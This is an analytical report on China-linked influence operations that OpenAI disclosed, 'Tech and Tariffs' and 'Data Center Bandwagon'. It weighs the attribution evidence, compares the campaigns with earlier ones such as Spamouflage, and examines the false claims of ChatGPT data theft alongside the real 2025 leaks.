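The messages' similarity to Beijing's public line reveals little about who was behind them. An official could have ordered them, a contractor could have written them to please a government client, or a nationalist with no client could have copied the themes from the news. Beijing publishes its line so that people will repeat it, and anyone who reads a Chinese newspaper can pick up words such as "hegemonism". Many foreign critics of Trump's tariffs also share parts of the argument without any connection to China.

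The operators' instructions to ChatGPT are better evidence of a link to Beijing than the themes of their messages. The request for content that would benefit the PRC makes it unlikely that its author was just a critic of tariffs who happened to agree with Beijing, but it doesn't identify an employer. In the earlier case that OpenAI called "Sneer Review", one user wrote in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. That was only the user's own description, but it named an institution, which can't be identified from similar wording alone. OpenAI reported no such statement from the "Tech and Tariffs" users and concluded only that the accounts were likely supporting activities "aligned with the interests of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

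The timing of the posts could have suggested access to instructions from inside the government, for example if the accounts had used an official phrase before officials used it in public, or had all dropped a subject on the day censors received an order to suppress it. OpenAI reported no such pattern, and nobody outside the company can look for one without the dates of the posts. The departures from the official line don't rule out a government order, since a government may use covert accounts to say what its diplomats cannot.

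## Who ran it, and how was it tied to false claims about ChatGPT?

Nobody has publicly identified the people behind "Tech and Tariffs". OpenAI concluded that the ChatGPT accounts "likely originated in China" and were likely supporting activities aligned with the Communist Party's interests, but it "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". The company published five clues: the language of the prompts, the use of VPNs, vocabulary typical of the Chinese police, one user's nickname for the accounts on X, and that user's instruction to favour the PRC. It used different evidence, the behaviour of accounts on X, to connect the campaign to the false stories about stolen ChatGPT data.

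### Language and location

Simplified Chinese makes operators from Taiwan or Hong Kong less likely, since people there normally use Traditional characters. But the operators could still be outside mainland China, because people in Singapore and Malaysia also write in Simplified, as do many emigrants from the mainland.

The VPNs are slight further evidence of location, because someone in Singapore or California can open ChatGPT without one. Together, the two clues fit a person in mainland China better than a person anywhere else, but they aren't evidence that the person was producing propaganda.

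In an earlier case, OpenAI also had users' hours of activity as a clue. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), its February threat report, describes users who drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, used VPNs and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. Such hours can help distinguish someone in China from an emigrant in America, but not from someone in Singapore, where the time is the same. OpenAI mentioned no such pattern for "Tech and Tariffs", though it may have seen one and left it out. It may also hold other unpublished evidence, such as payment details.

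### The vocabulary of the police

The users' office work reveals more about who they were. According to OpenAI, their prompts repeatedly contained terms consistent with people "associated with China's public security system", the Chinese name for the police. The Ministry of Public Security heads this system, followed by provincial departments, city and county bureaus, and local stations.

Goto and Seto (2025), of a research institute at Japan's defence ministry, explain in *The Chinese Ministry of Public Security as an External Influence Agency* that the police also protect the party's hold on power. They report that a national meeting of police chiefs in January 2024 ranked China's "political security" second among the Ministry of Public Security's missions, after the party's absolute leadership. Political security tasks included cracking down on harmful information online.

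Chinese police assess "public opinion risk" to try to predict which complaints will grow, so that officials can answer or suppress them early. The Chinese word for public opinion in this sense is yuqing (舆情). ChinaFile's *Message Control*, an investigation of the companies that sell opinion monitoring to Chinese government offices, explains that officials use the word for something they must watch and contain. A complaint about a school or a police officer can spread online within hours, and superiors who see it may punish the local officials. In 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, told government agencies at all levels to monitor public opinion and respond to it.

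The police have an extra reason to do this because many of the complaints are about them. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Early Warning for Police-Related Online Public Opinion Based on Deep Learning*, describe a warning system built at China People's Police University. They collected 450,097 posts about 15 episodes, including a fatal police shooting and a traffic police post that readers thought sexist. Their system uses 23 hourly measures, such as the number of reposts and the share of negative comments, to sort the risk into four levels.

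The "Tech and Tariffs" users wanted similar assessments. Besides protests and school bullying, OpenAI listed crowd movements in Shanghai, incidents involving the police, traffic enforcement, and petitioning (taking a grievance to a higher government office). The list as a whole looks like police work, though many Chinese offices worry about one or two of these subjects. The monitoring system the users asked ChatGPT to design also fits police work, since "key persons" is a term Chinese police use for people they keep under watch.

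However, Chinese police buy much of this work from companies. ChinaFile analysed about 3,100 government procurement notices from 2007 to August 2020. Among the notices of awarded contracts, propaganda departments and related information offices appeared most often, followed by the police. In 2019, for example, the Beijing traffic police asked for at least three professional analysts to provide warnings around the clock. An employee of the winning company would describe the same incidents in the same words as a police officer.

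Some of the offices also ordered "Internet Commenters" as part of the package, so one company could have supplied both the risk assessments and the bulk comments, the combination OpenAI found. Its clients could also have been interested in foreign readers. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of the investigation, notes that national, provincial and even some county agencies had sought monitoring of opinion abroad.

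Shanghai is the only Chinese city OpenAI named in its account of the requests. The users may have had a client there, but Shanghai has about 25 million people and could have come up for other reasons.

### Would the police make cartoons about tariffs?

Chinese police have run propaganda aimed at foreign audiences before, according to US prosecutors. Goto and Seto describe a police team called the 912 Special Project Working Group. In 2023, US prosecutors charged 34 alleged members, all officers of the ministry or Beijing's police, accusing the group of using social media to spread the party's approved messages and intimidate its critics. Goto and Seto trace this kind of work to a security doctrine that Xi announced in 2014, under which threats to the party from inside and outside China are part of the same problem.

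By February 2026, OpenAI had found another probable police operation, with much better evidence. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about the propaganda work. The reports suggested at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The "Tech and Tariffs" users also edited work reports, but OpenAI published nothing comparable from them. The police vocabulary it described came from requests about events inside China, not from the work on tariffs.

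OpenAI also did not specify whether the same people produced the risk assessments and the cartoons. It attributed the police vocabulary to the accounts as a group. If different accounts produced the two, the vocabulary is evidence about the cartoonist only if OpenAI was right to put those accounts in the same cluster.

A contractor could even have made the cartoons without an order, as a sample to attract a buyer. In March 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security. It sometimes hacked people on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data to the bureaus. One of its products, the "Public Opinion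 Guidance and Control Platform (Overseas)", let customers take over accounts on X, track keywords and post. No court has tested these allegations against the defendants, who were still at large when the department announced the charges.

### "Water army"

One of the users called the social media accounts they operated a "water army" (水军, shuijun), a term for a group of coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The word ordinarily means "navy", and the slang use plays on "pouring water", internet slang for filling a forum with worthless posts. Companies in China have long hired water armies to praise their products or attack competitors.

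The phrase is good evidence of deception, because the user was instructing a chatbot, apparently in private, and had no obvious reason to describe ordinary accounts this way. It is much weaker evidence about who employed the user. The procurement notices that ChinaFile studied use the more respectable term "Internet Commenters", and Chinese police arrest people who run water armies for profit. A police officer could still use the slang, but it would come at least as naturally to someone in online marketing.

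The same user told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit the PRC. OpenAI listed this instruction alongside the remark, but the two are not independent clues, because both show what one person thought they were doing. OpenAI did not report similar statements from the other users.

### OpenAI's conclusion and the embassy's reply

The users were most likely employees of a police office or of a company that worked for one, but the published evidence is not enough to tell which. A nationalist working alone is unlikely, because such a person might make cartoons of Trump but would have little reason to assess the risk from complaints about traffic police. A hoax meant to frame China is even less likely, because the hoaxer would have had to fill ChatGPT sessions with dull Chinese office work on the chance that OpenAI's investigators would read it.

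OpenAI's own conclusion is more cautious. The phrase "aligned with the interests of the CCP" is not an accusation against the Chinese government, because people can act in line with a party's interests without taking orders or money from it. OpenAI was more specific about the data-center group, whose users it thought probably worked for a private contractor with provincial government clients.

Axios reported that OpenAI could not directly attribute the tariff group, and CyberScoop noted that the company had not attributed either operation directly to the Chinese government. But Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, wrote of "China-backed operatives", which implies state support that OpenAI had not established for "Tech and Tariffs".

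The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not familiar with OpenAI's research, that it opposed "groundless attacks or smears", and that Beijing wanted AI to be "a force for good and for all". The embassy rejected the accusation in general terms but did not address the accounts, the cartoons or the police vocabulary. It could hardly have answered in detail on the day of publication, and OpenAI had not named an institution for it to defend.

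### The "ChatGPT compromise" accounts

Beginning in late 2025, OpenAI identified a set of X accounts whose owners claimed, in varying words, that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI called these the "ChatGPT compromise" accounts and considered them likely inauthentic. It did not publish how many there were.

OpenAI was inconsistent about how certain it was that "Tech and Tariffs" was linked to the network attacking the company. In the introduction to its report, it wrote that the campaign "was connected to" the network. In the detailed account, which fits the evidence better, it wrote only that the X accounts "appeared to be connected" to the campaign and that the posts about data theft were "likely part of the same X network".

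None of the "ChatGPT compromise" accounts appeared to have posted text written by OpenAI's models. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI monitors how its products are used. The investigators therefore could not match these posts with their own records and had to rely mainly on the accounts' public activity on X.

The reposts are the strongest evidence of this kind. A ChatGPT account in the "Tech and Tariffs" group generated the post about US intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks, and "ChatGPT compromise" accounts then reposted it. OpenAI published screenshots of one X account that had reposted this text and also complained that its own ChatGPT data had been exposed. For these reposts, OpenAI's records show where the text came from, though not who reposted it.

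OpenAI found that the "ChatGPT compromise" accounts repeatedly interacted with the campaign's accounts and amplified them. A real person angry about a loss of privacy might share a single post about phone hacking, but is unlikely to find the campaign's accounts again and again by chance. The accounts OpenAI examined most closely all had few or no followers, so a stranger would rarely come across their posts.

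OpenAI's other main piece of evidence is that accounts from both sets quoted the same tweet, sharing it with their own comments, within a few hours of each other. The tweet came from a verified account that had nothing to do with the operation. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted it and found that all of them appeared to be inauthentic. If no real person quoted the tweet, its popularity cannot explain why both sets found it at about the same time.

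OpenAI's text leaves out details needed to judge how strong this coincidence is, such as how many fake accounts quoted the tweet. Thirty accounts quoting one obscure tweet would be hard to explain without coordination, while three would be less remarkable. The reasoning may also be circular, if the investigators judged the accounts fake partly because they quoted the tweet.

The profiles are weaker evidence, because recent creation dates and a handful of posts are typical of spammers' accounts and those of real people who have just joined X, as well as of fake accounts made for a single campaign.

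The suspensions by X are evidence that the accounts were fake, because a second company with its own data acted against them, apparently on its own initiative. The suspensions do not show that one group ran all the accounts, since X's reasons are not public and its ordinary spam filters might have removed the accounts without anyone at the company noticing a political campaign.

### A shared supplier

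The main alternative to a single operation is that separate customers rented fake accounts from the same supplier. If one customer wanted to spread anti-tariff posts and another wanted to damage OpenAI, the supplier could have used the same accounts for both. That would explain the reposts, the shared tweet and the similar creation dates without any common plan.

China has businesses of this kind. ChinaFile cites a 2020 investigation in which the news organisation ProPublica connected more than 10,000 fake Twitter accounts to an internet marketing firm in Beijing. The state-owned China News Service had hired the firm to increase its influence on Twitter. Such a firm could also have private customers, so the person who ordered the attack on OpenAI might have had a commercial motive, or might not have been in China.

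The accounts' short histories count slightly against this explanation. Accounts for hire usually promote many customers, and OpenAI did not mention any unrelated advertising in these accounts' posts. But OpenAI did not publish the accounts' full histories, and a supplier may create new accounts for each job.

OpenAI's phrase "the same X network" could describe a supplier serving several customers, but its explanation of the motive assumes that whoever ordered the posts shared Beijing's aims. The company compared the data-theft posts with earlier Chinese attacks on foreign rare-earth firms and suggested that the purpose was to harm a competitor in an industry Beijing cares about. The campaign also resembled an older network, and one of the campaign's accounts posted that network's images of Marcos, but OpenAI said the similarity was insufficient to prove a connection.

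### Had anyone stolen ChatGPT data?

OpenAI called the allegations "entirely false". According to CyberScoop, Nimmo told reporters that the alleged widespread breach of user data "never happened". OpenAI's summary mentions no evidence in the posts beyond the personal stories, which were invented if the account owners were. But some data about ChatGPT users did leak in 2025, in three separate incidents.

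Before the campaign began, OpenAI removed a ChatGPT feature that let people share a conversation and make it discoverable through search engines. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reported that August that the removal followed complaints about privacy. The company called the feature a "short-lived experiment". Strangers could read private conversations, but no one had stolen them. Users had to opt in, even if some did not understand what they were agreeing to.

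That autumn two consultants, Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić, found what looked like ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches brought up their pages. heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reports that OpenAI did not directly confirm the leak but said it had fixed a corresponding error. According to TechSpot, when ChatGPT searched the web, Google sometimes recorded part of the user's prompt as a search. OpenAI called the problem a routing glitch that had briefly affected a small number of searches.

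This incident exposed the text of real prompts, which may have contained private details. But website owners saw the prompts by accident, and Search Console does not show who typed a search. Someone who put their own name in a prompt could have been harmed, but the leak did not give anyone access to their account or other conversations.

The third incident was a real theft from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study how people used its website for developers. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that hackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a fraudulent text message and that Mixpanel detected them on 8 November. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives the date as 9 November. The attacker copied customer data, which Mixpanel shared with OpenAI on 25 November, and OpenAI announced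 the theft the next day. The table shows what OpenAI said the data contained.

| May have been in the stolen data | Not exposed, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Name and email address | Chats, prompts and responses |
| Approximate location (city, state, country) | Passwords and access credentials |
| Browser and operating system | Payment details |
| Referring websites | Government IDs |
| User or organisation ID | Keys that let software use OpenAI's models |

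OpenAI first said that the theft affected only developers who used its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach* therefore reported that ChatGPT users were not affected. OpenAI corrected this on 19 December. The theft had also affected "a limited number of ChatGPT users" who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

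After the Mixpanel theft, a post claiming only that someone had compromised some ChatGPT users' data would have been true. The people posting on X went further, claiming to be victims and blaming the loss for damage to their lives. The thieves got enough data to write convincing fraudulent emails, which OpenAI warned customers to expect, but not the data most likely to cause that kind of damage, such as conversations, passwords or card numbers.

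"Entirely false" therefore fairly describes the stories attributed to invented people and the claim of a mass theft from OpenAI's own systems. But some ChatGPT users' data was stolen in late 2025. Because OpenAI's June report did not mention Mixpanel, readers could easily take "entirely false" to mean that no user data was stolen.

The operators may have got the idea from news of the theft at Mixpanel, which would have made their stories more believable. But OpenAI dated the first posts only to "late 2025", so the posts may equally have started before anyone outside OpenAI and Mixpanel knew about the theft.

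## Which earlier China-linked campaigns does it resemble?

OpenAI compared the false stories about stolen ChatGPT data with a 2022 campaign against rare-earth companies to explain why operators in China would attack OpenAI. The comments and cartoons about tariffs have closer precedents, including one that OpenAI did not mention.

### The attacks on rare-earth companies

Since 2019 researchers have followed a network of fake accounts that promotes the Chinese government's interests. Many call it Spamouflage, while the security firm Mandiant calls it DRAGONBRIDGE. In a report republished by the security news site HSToday, Mandiant said the network had thousands of accounts on many platforms. In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, attributed the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

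In June 2022, Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, both reported that the network had begun attacking Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company that was planning a processing plant in Texas with Pentagon money. *The CCP’s information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas* (Zhang, 2022) describes this as the first time ASPI had seen the network attack a business for strategic purposes.

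The operators accused Lynas of polluting the area around its refinery in Malaysia, called for a boycott and told investors not to buy its shares. They exploited a real dispute. Malaysian residents had raised health concerns in 2019, although several reviews, including one by the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that the company was complying with the rules. One account combined a photo of a real protest with one of a child near an unrelated mine in Guatemala. Other accounts posed as Americans worried about pollution and invented protests in the United States.

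The network later attacked two more companies, Canada's Appia and USA Rare Earth, over actual or possible plans to produce rare earths. It also criticised President Biden's decision to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to speed up American mining of critical minerals.

The posts seem to have drawn little interest. Mandiant, quoted by Defense One (2022), found "only limited engagement by seemingly real individuals". Zhang also found little interaction, though one investment account said it was shocked by the pollution claims. The operators carelessly attacked Mark Lynas, an environmental writer with no connection to the company. But they were persistent, and in August 2022 the chief executive of Lynas, Amanda Lacaze, told The Japan Times (2022) that the company still saw the posts every day and that the messages were "exactly the same".

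In both the earlier campaign and the 2025 posts, fake accounts spread false claims of harm by a company, and accounts that were probably in the same network attacked US industrial policy. But the earlier operators had a more concrete aim, which was to get Texans to oppose a particular plant. Mandiant considered the targeting of specific audiences the most worrying part of that campaign. OpenAI did not identify any decision that the 2025 data-theft stories might have influenced. At most, a reader who believed them might have stopped using ChatGPT.

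### Do such attacks follow China's five-year plans?

OpenAI argued that the two cases had a common cause. China's 14th Five-Year Plan, published in 2021, named "high end rare earth functional materials" as a priority, and the network attacked rare-earth companies the next year. In October 2025 the party's Fourth Plenum recommended giving AI a higher priority in the next plan, and fake accounts then attacked OpenAI. OpenAI called this a "useful parallel". If the pattern is general, companies could use China's plans to judge whether they are likely to become targets.

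Two cases are not enough to establish that, especially since OpenAI chose them after the fact. OpenAI started with an attack on itself, looked for an earlier attack on a company, and found a matching priority for each. It did not count the companies that Chinese operators attacked in other industries, or the companies in priority industries that they did not attack. Each plan has so many priorities that almost any technology company would match one.

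ASPI's *Shadow Play* (2023) describes a third case that shows the problem, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that criticised and spread disinformation about Apple and Intel. Intel fits OpenAI's argument because semiconductors are a Chinese priority, and Apple fits too, though less clearly. But ASPI thought a commercial company might be running the channels with some direction, funding or encouragement from the state. Such a company could have chosen famous American brands because they attract viewers.

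The dates also fit poorly with OpenAI's argument. ASPI tracked the Lynas posts from March 2022, about a year after the plan came out, and saw them increase when Lynas announced a $120 million Pentagon contract that June. The attacks on Appia and USA Rare Earth also followed news about production. The operators seem to have been reacting to their targets' actions. The 2021 plan had already listed AI among the technologies China most wanted to develop, so the plenum can't easily explain why an attack on OpenAI began in late 2025 rather than in, say, 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

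The motives also differ. ASPI and Mandiant thought the 2022 operators wanted to protect China's dominance of the rare-earth market from new competitors. OpenAI acknowledged that AI, by contrast, is an industry "where the US is leading". A country may have reason to damage a rival whether it is behind or ahead, but the theory then becomes less specific, because it predicts attacks in both cases.

Attacks on companies are a small part of what Chinese operators do. A 2022 news report, *Pro-China digital campaign targets mining firms*, cited researchers who considered operations against a specific strategic industry rare. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said most Chinese operations are aimed at Chinese people living in the West or at China's neighbours, "lately Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines", according to News Times' *China-linked influence operations tap US divisions on AI* (2026).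 Later that year X announced it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which only about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. X did not explain what the rest were doing, as the former Stanford researcher DiResta pointed out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*.

A proper test would compare all the foreign companies that such networks attacked over several years with similar companies they ignored. Without one, the rare-earth case supports only the weaker claim that operators linked to China have smeared a foreign competitor before, so they could plausibly do the same to OpenAI.

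### Earlier campaigns about tariffs and technology

The closest precedent for the tariff posts is a network that the research company Graphika exposed in May 2025. Graphika's *Tariff Tirade* (le Roux, 2025) describes more than 1,000 X accounts whose operators posed as people in the United States and other countries. They copied posts from real users and promoted the same hashtags and news articles together. They portrayed Trump's tariffs as damage America was doing to its own economy.

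The cartoon in which Trump saws through his own ladder also presents the tariffs as self-destructive. The network Graphika described and "Tech and Tariffs" both used fake accounts on X to attack Trump's tariffs, about half a year apart. The main difference is that the earlier operators emphasized the harm to Americans, while the later ones emphasized Washington's wish to dominate technology. OpenAI did not discuss Graphika's findings in its June 2026 report. The similarity is no evidence that the same people were involved, since many of Trump's American critics were also calling the tariffs self-destructive.

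An earlier, probably Chinese operation took a different approach by arguing both for and against tariffs. OpenAI named it "Uncle Spam" and described it in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025). After a tip from Meta, the company banned ChatGPT accounts whose users had written the comments. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) includes a screenshot of two posts, one on each side. The users often wrote for opposing sides in the same session, which suggested to OpenAI that they wanted to deepen American divisions and did not care which side won.

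The operators of "Uncle Spam" were not completely even-handed, since they also invented American military veterans who criticised the Trump administration and made a "Veterans for Justice" logo for one of them. On tariffs, though, they argued both sides, while OpenAI reported only criticism from "Tech and Tariffs". Arguing both sides can make Americans angrier with each other, but one-sided criticism is a much better way to make Italians or Japanese distrust the United States. Like "Tech and Tariffs", "Uncle Spam" attracted little attention. Most of its X posts received few or no likes, even though some of its accounts had thousands of followers.

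"Sneer Review", another operation in the June 2025 report, also brought up tariffs. Its users wrote comments for and against the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and some of those in favour argued that the country could no longer afford aid because of the hardship tariffs had caused. The operation resembles "Tech and Tariffs" mostly because both groups combined propaganda for foreigners with paperwork that suggested links to the police. Besides the performance review, the "Sneer Review" users had ChatGPT write an essay, in the style of an official police document, on how members of China's public security organisations should cultivate self-discipline.

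Shadow Play covered more of the campaign's subjects than any of these. Its videos dealt with the "tech war", rare earths, electric vehicles and semiconductors, and predicted that America's alliances would break apart. But its makers also praised China at length and claimed it was winning, whereas the "Tech and Tariffs" users kept China out of their cartoons. The format was different too. Shadow Play published more than 4,500 videos, many of them essays with AI voiceovers. By December 2023 its channels had nearly 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. ASPI could not rule out that some of these were fake, but it saw signs of a genuine audience in the comments. If that audience was genuine, US-China technological competition can attract viewers, and other campaigns met indifference more because of how their operators presented and distributed the material than because of the subject.

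### The images of President Marcos

In October 2025 OpenAI reported on the operation it called "Nine—emdash Line", after China's "nine-dash line" in the South China Sea and the long dashes in the operators' posts. Besides the posts about Vietnam, the operators insulted Hong Kong democracy activists in Cantonese and alleged that Marcos took drugs and manipulated elections. They also wrote a little about American politics.

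The evidence linking "Tech and Tariffs" to the older operation is a single X account that posted both a Trump cartoon and the Marcos drug image. An account from the older operation had shared a video of the same supposed scene. OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

OpenAI did not give its reasons, but there are good ones. Anyone on X could have copied the image. The video did not come from OpenAI's models, so the company could not trace it to a ChatGPT user, and the Philippine government had publicly denounced it as a deepfake or altered footage. The video was also not original to "Nine—emdash Line". According to OpenAI, ASPI had already found that an earlier campaign resembling Spamouflage used some of the same videos.

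Marcos is also a popular target. In February 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described a probably Chinese network on X that portrayed him as illegitimate. FDD (2026) had stronger evidence of location than a shared picture, because X's location feature showed that several accounts were in Hong Kong or had connected through the Chinese version of its Android app. Two groups attacking him could easily use the same material because one copied the other or someone sent it to both.

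The same people could have run both campaigns. "Nine—emdash Line" kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, so its operators were still active and would have needed new accounts to keep using ChatGPT. To show that they had joined or become the "Tech and Tariffs" group, OpenAI would need evidence that is harder to copy than an image, such as a shared email address, payment card or device. OpenAI reported no such link and concluded only that the overlap "reinforces the impression of a nexus" of Chinese activity on X.

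### "Cyber special operations"

The most interesting comparison is with the police operation described in OpenAI's February 2026 report. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised China over human rights in Inner Mongolia. One of the plan's six parts was to stir up Japanese anger about US tariffs to distract people from relations with China.

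ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI then searched for the hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and Blogspot, next to cartoons attacking Takaichi and complaints about the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farmers. Most of the accounts were created in late October.

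Both campaigns involved tariffs, cartoons, Japanese-language criticism of the United States and harassment of dissidents. Both also used X accounts created at about the same time and left signs of a connection with the police. The tariff material may have served different purposes, since in the Japanese case it supported an attack on one politician. OpenAI placed both cases in a "broader pattern" of Chinese misuse but did not claim that the same people ran them.

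The February report also gives a reason not to make that claim. The user wrote that 300 people were doing such work in one province and referred to similar teams in others. Teams serving the same government during the same trade dispute would be likely to choose similar subjects without any direct contact. They would probably fail in similar ways too. The user's unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments.

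### Why did they use an American chatbot?

The user's reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two of the Chinese open-weight models that the police strategy favoured. A team that runs such a model itself keeps its prompts away from foreign investigators, but the "Tech and Tariffs" users sent theirs, including the remark about a "water army", to an American company. OpenAI called it "ironic" that operators attacking American AI had relied on it, and said it could not determine why. The explanations below are therefore conjecture.

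Someone who writes in Chinese and needs colloquial English, Italian and Japanese may prefer ChatGPT because its results are better. But by late 2025 Chinese models also wrote fluent English, so ChatGPT's advantage would have been small for comments of a sentence or two. It may have been greater for cartoons with readable English labels, although Chinese image models could produce those too.

Chinese chatbots may also have been inconvenient for the group's other work. Companies that offer them to the public in China have to filter politically sensitive content, and a request to assess the risk from a protest could easily trigger the filter. Running an open-weight model privately avoids some of this filtering, but a small contractor might not have bothered to install one and provide a powerful enough computer.

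Habit seems more likely than either. In its October report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the surveillance requests from users linked to Chinese government bodies appeared to be "individual rather than institutional". Even if an office has a policy of using local models, an employee with a quota of comments may use whatever works best. The law-enforcement user, for example, pasted into ChatGPT reports about a strategy of using Chinese models.

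The choice is also less puzzling given that OpenAI sees only the people who use its products. A team that used only DeepSeek or Qwen would never appear in its records. Some of these operators may have used both ChatGPT and a Chinese model. OpenAI has reported several groups that moved between models, and ASPI found that Shadow Play used avatars from both the British company Synthesia and the Chinese company Sogou. If the "Tech and Tariffs" users also had a Chinese model, they could have written the data-theft stories with it and kept ChatGPT for work they thought OpenAI was less likely to notice.

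## How did it differ from the data-center campaign?

The users behind "Data Center Bandwagon" wrote mainly about American electricity bills, which they blamed on AI data centers. They posed as Americans and built their posts around real news. They also left OpenAI much more evidence of how they worked than the tariff group did.

### Comics about a capacity auction

OpenAI says the users asked ChatGPT for comic strips about prices in a power grid operator's capacity auction, based on reporting in a regional newspaper. Grid operators use these auctions to secure enough power stations for the hours of highest demand. The operator forecasts peak demand for a future year, and power-station owners name the price at which they would promise to be available. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and the most expensive offer it accepts generally sets the price for all of them.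 The owners earn this money on top of what they get for selling electricity, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

New data centers raise the forecast peak demand, so the grid operator has to buy more capacity. That can push up the price for everyone in the region, including households that never use AI. The users told ChatGPT to make this argument in its comments.

OpenAI did not name the grid operator, but it was almost certainly PJM Interconnection, which serves Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, searched data from suspended X accounts for the campaign's hashtag #capacityauction and found 90 posts, all from January 2026. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that several linked to local coverage of PJM's auction for 2027/2028. The price in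 that auction reached its cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day, or about $122,000 per megawatt per year, and PJM still fell short of its reliability target.

The users' basic argument was reasonable, since PJM's independent market monitor blames data centers for a 75.5 percent increase in the region's power costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts*. The cartoons were cruder, with executives and robots carrying bags of money while "ordinary people" bear the costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026).

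Likely inauthentic accounts on X posted the comics and comments alongside links to real news stories about the auctions and data centers' demand for power. The users also had ChatGPT add text to generic pictures of the electricity market to suggest that ordinary people were subsidising AI. They chose their hashtags less carefully. Few people outside the power industry would look up #capacityauction, and #datacentersuccess sounds like promotion for data centers.

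### Teacher Li and the former police officer

The group's other audience was Chinese people living abroad. The users asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", whose X account publishes news and footage that censors suppress in China. They also asked for short insults to direct at the account, but ChatGPT refused to write them. Their other targets included the political commentators Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi and an X account called SydneyDaddy1.

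Several Chinese operations have targeted Li. In February, OpenAI described an X account that had posted nine replies, some of them insulting, to one of Li's tweets in January 2025. The account then posted nothing until that November, when it attacked Takaichi.

The users also tried to get a real person to criticise the United States. They posed as Chinese immigrants living there, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, and wanted to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to expose America's "dark side". They asked ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber, urging that the former officer speak about the failures of US policy.

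If the outreach had worked, the criticism would have come from someone with a real name and history, who might never have learned who was behind the request. OpenAI thought using invented immigrants to influence a real commentator was new, although in 2023 US prosecutors had accused Chinese police officers of trying to recruit sympathetic influencers. OpenAI did not report whether the YouTuber or the former officer replied.

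### How the group ran its accounts

The data-center users asked ChatGPT for code that would log in to accounts automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. They also used it for clerical jobs, such as extracting usernames from text and formatting data for worksheets.

According to their work reports, they wanted believable accounts that would last, attractive content that would reach more people in the target regions, and preparation for enforcement by the platforms. One report on Facebook recommended giving personas an everyday life, combining ordinary posts with paid advertising, and taking precautions against detection.

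The accounts Linvill found on X fell far short of these plans. Each had posted only two or three times before X suspended it. OpenAI wrote that the group's material appeared on "multiple social media platforms", but OpenAI published only posts from X, so it is unclear how much of the Facebook plan the users carried out.

### The two campaigns side by side

| | Data Center Bandwagon | Tech and Tariffs |
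|---|---|---|
| Likely operator | Social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients | Unknown; prompts contained police vocabulary |
| Main audience | Americans, then Chinese people abroad | Readers in several countries, probably including the United States |
| Languages requested | English and Chinese | English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese |
| Platforms | X and others, according to OpenAI | X |
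| Central message | AI data centers raise household electricity bills | The United States wants to dominate technology and make the rules |
| Claimed identities | Americans of various backgrounds, including Chinese immigrants | Not described |
| Use of real news | Comics based on newspaper reporting; links to news stories | None reported |
| Other requests to ChatGPT | Code for managing accounts, data formatting, work reports | Public opinion risk assessments, a design for a monitoring system, work reports |
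| What ChatGPT refused | Insults against Li Ying | No refusal reported; only general advice on the monitoring system |
| Attacks on OpenAI | None reported | Probably part of the same X network as the false data-theft stories |

The operators may have been more alike than the table suggests. OpenAI could say more about the data-center users, perhaps because they uploaded more revealing documents, but the tariff users may also have worked for a private company with a police force as its client. Shanghai, the only city OpenAI named in connection with the tariff users' requests, has a provincial-level government, which fits the description of the contractor's clients. But mainland China has 31 governments of that rank, so this is very weak evidence of a connection.

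The campaigns differed much more clearly in their messages. The data-center users began with a complaint that many Americans already had, while the tariff users began with Beijing's complaint about American power. A reader in PJM's territory could see that their electricity bill had gone up and then oppose a data center planned nearby. A cartoon about the "Global Future" gave readers nothing similar to check or do.

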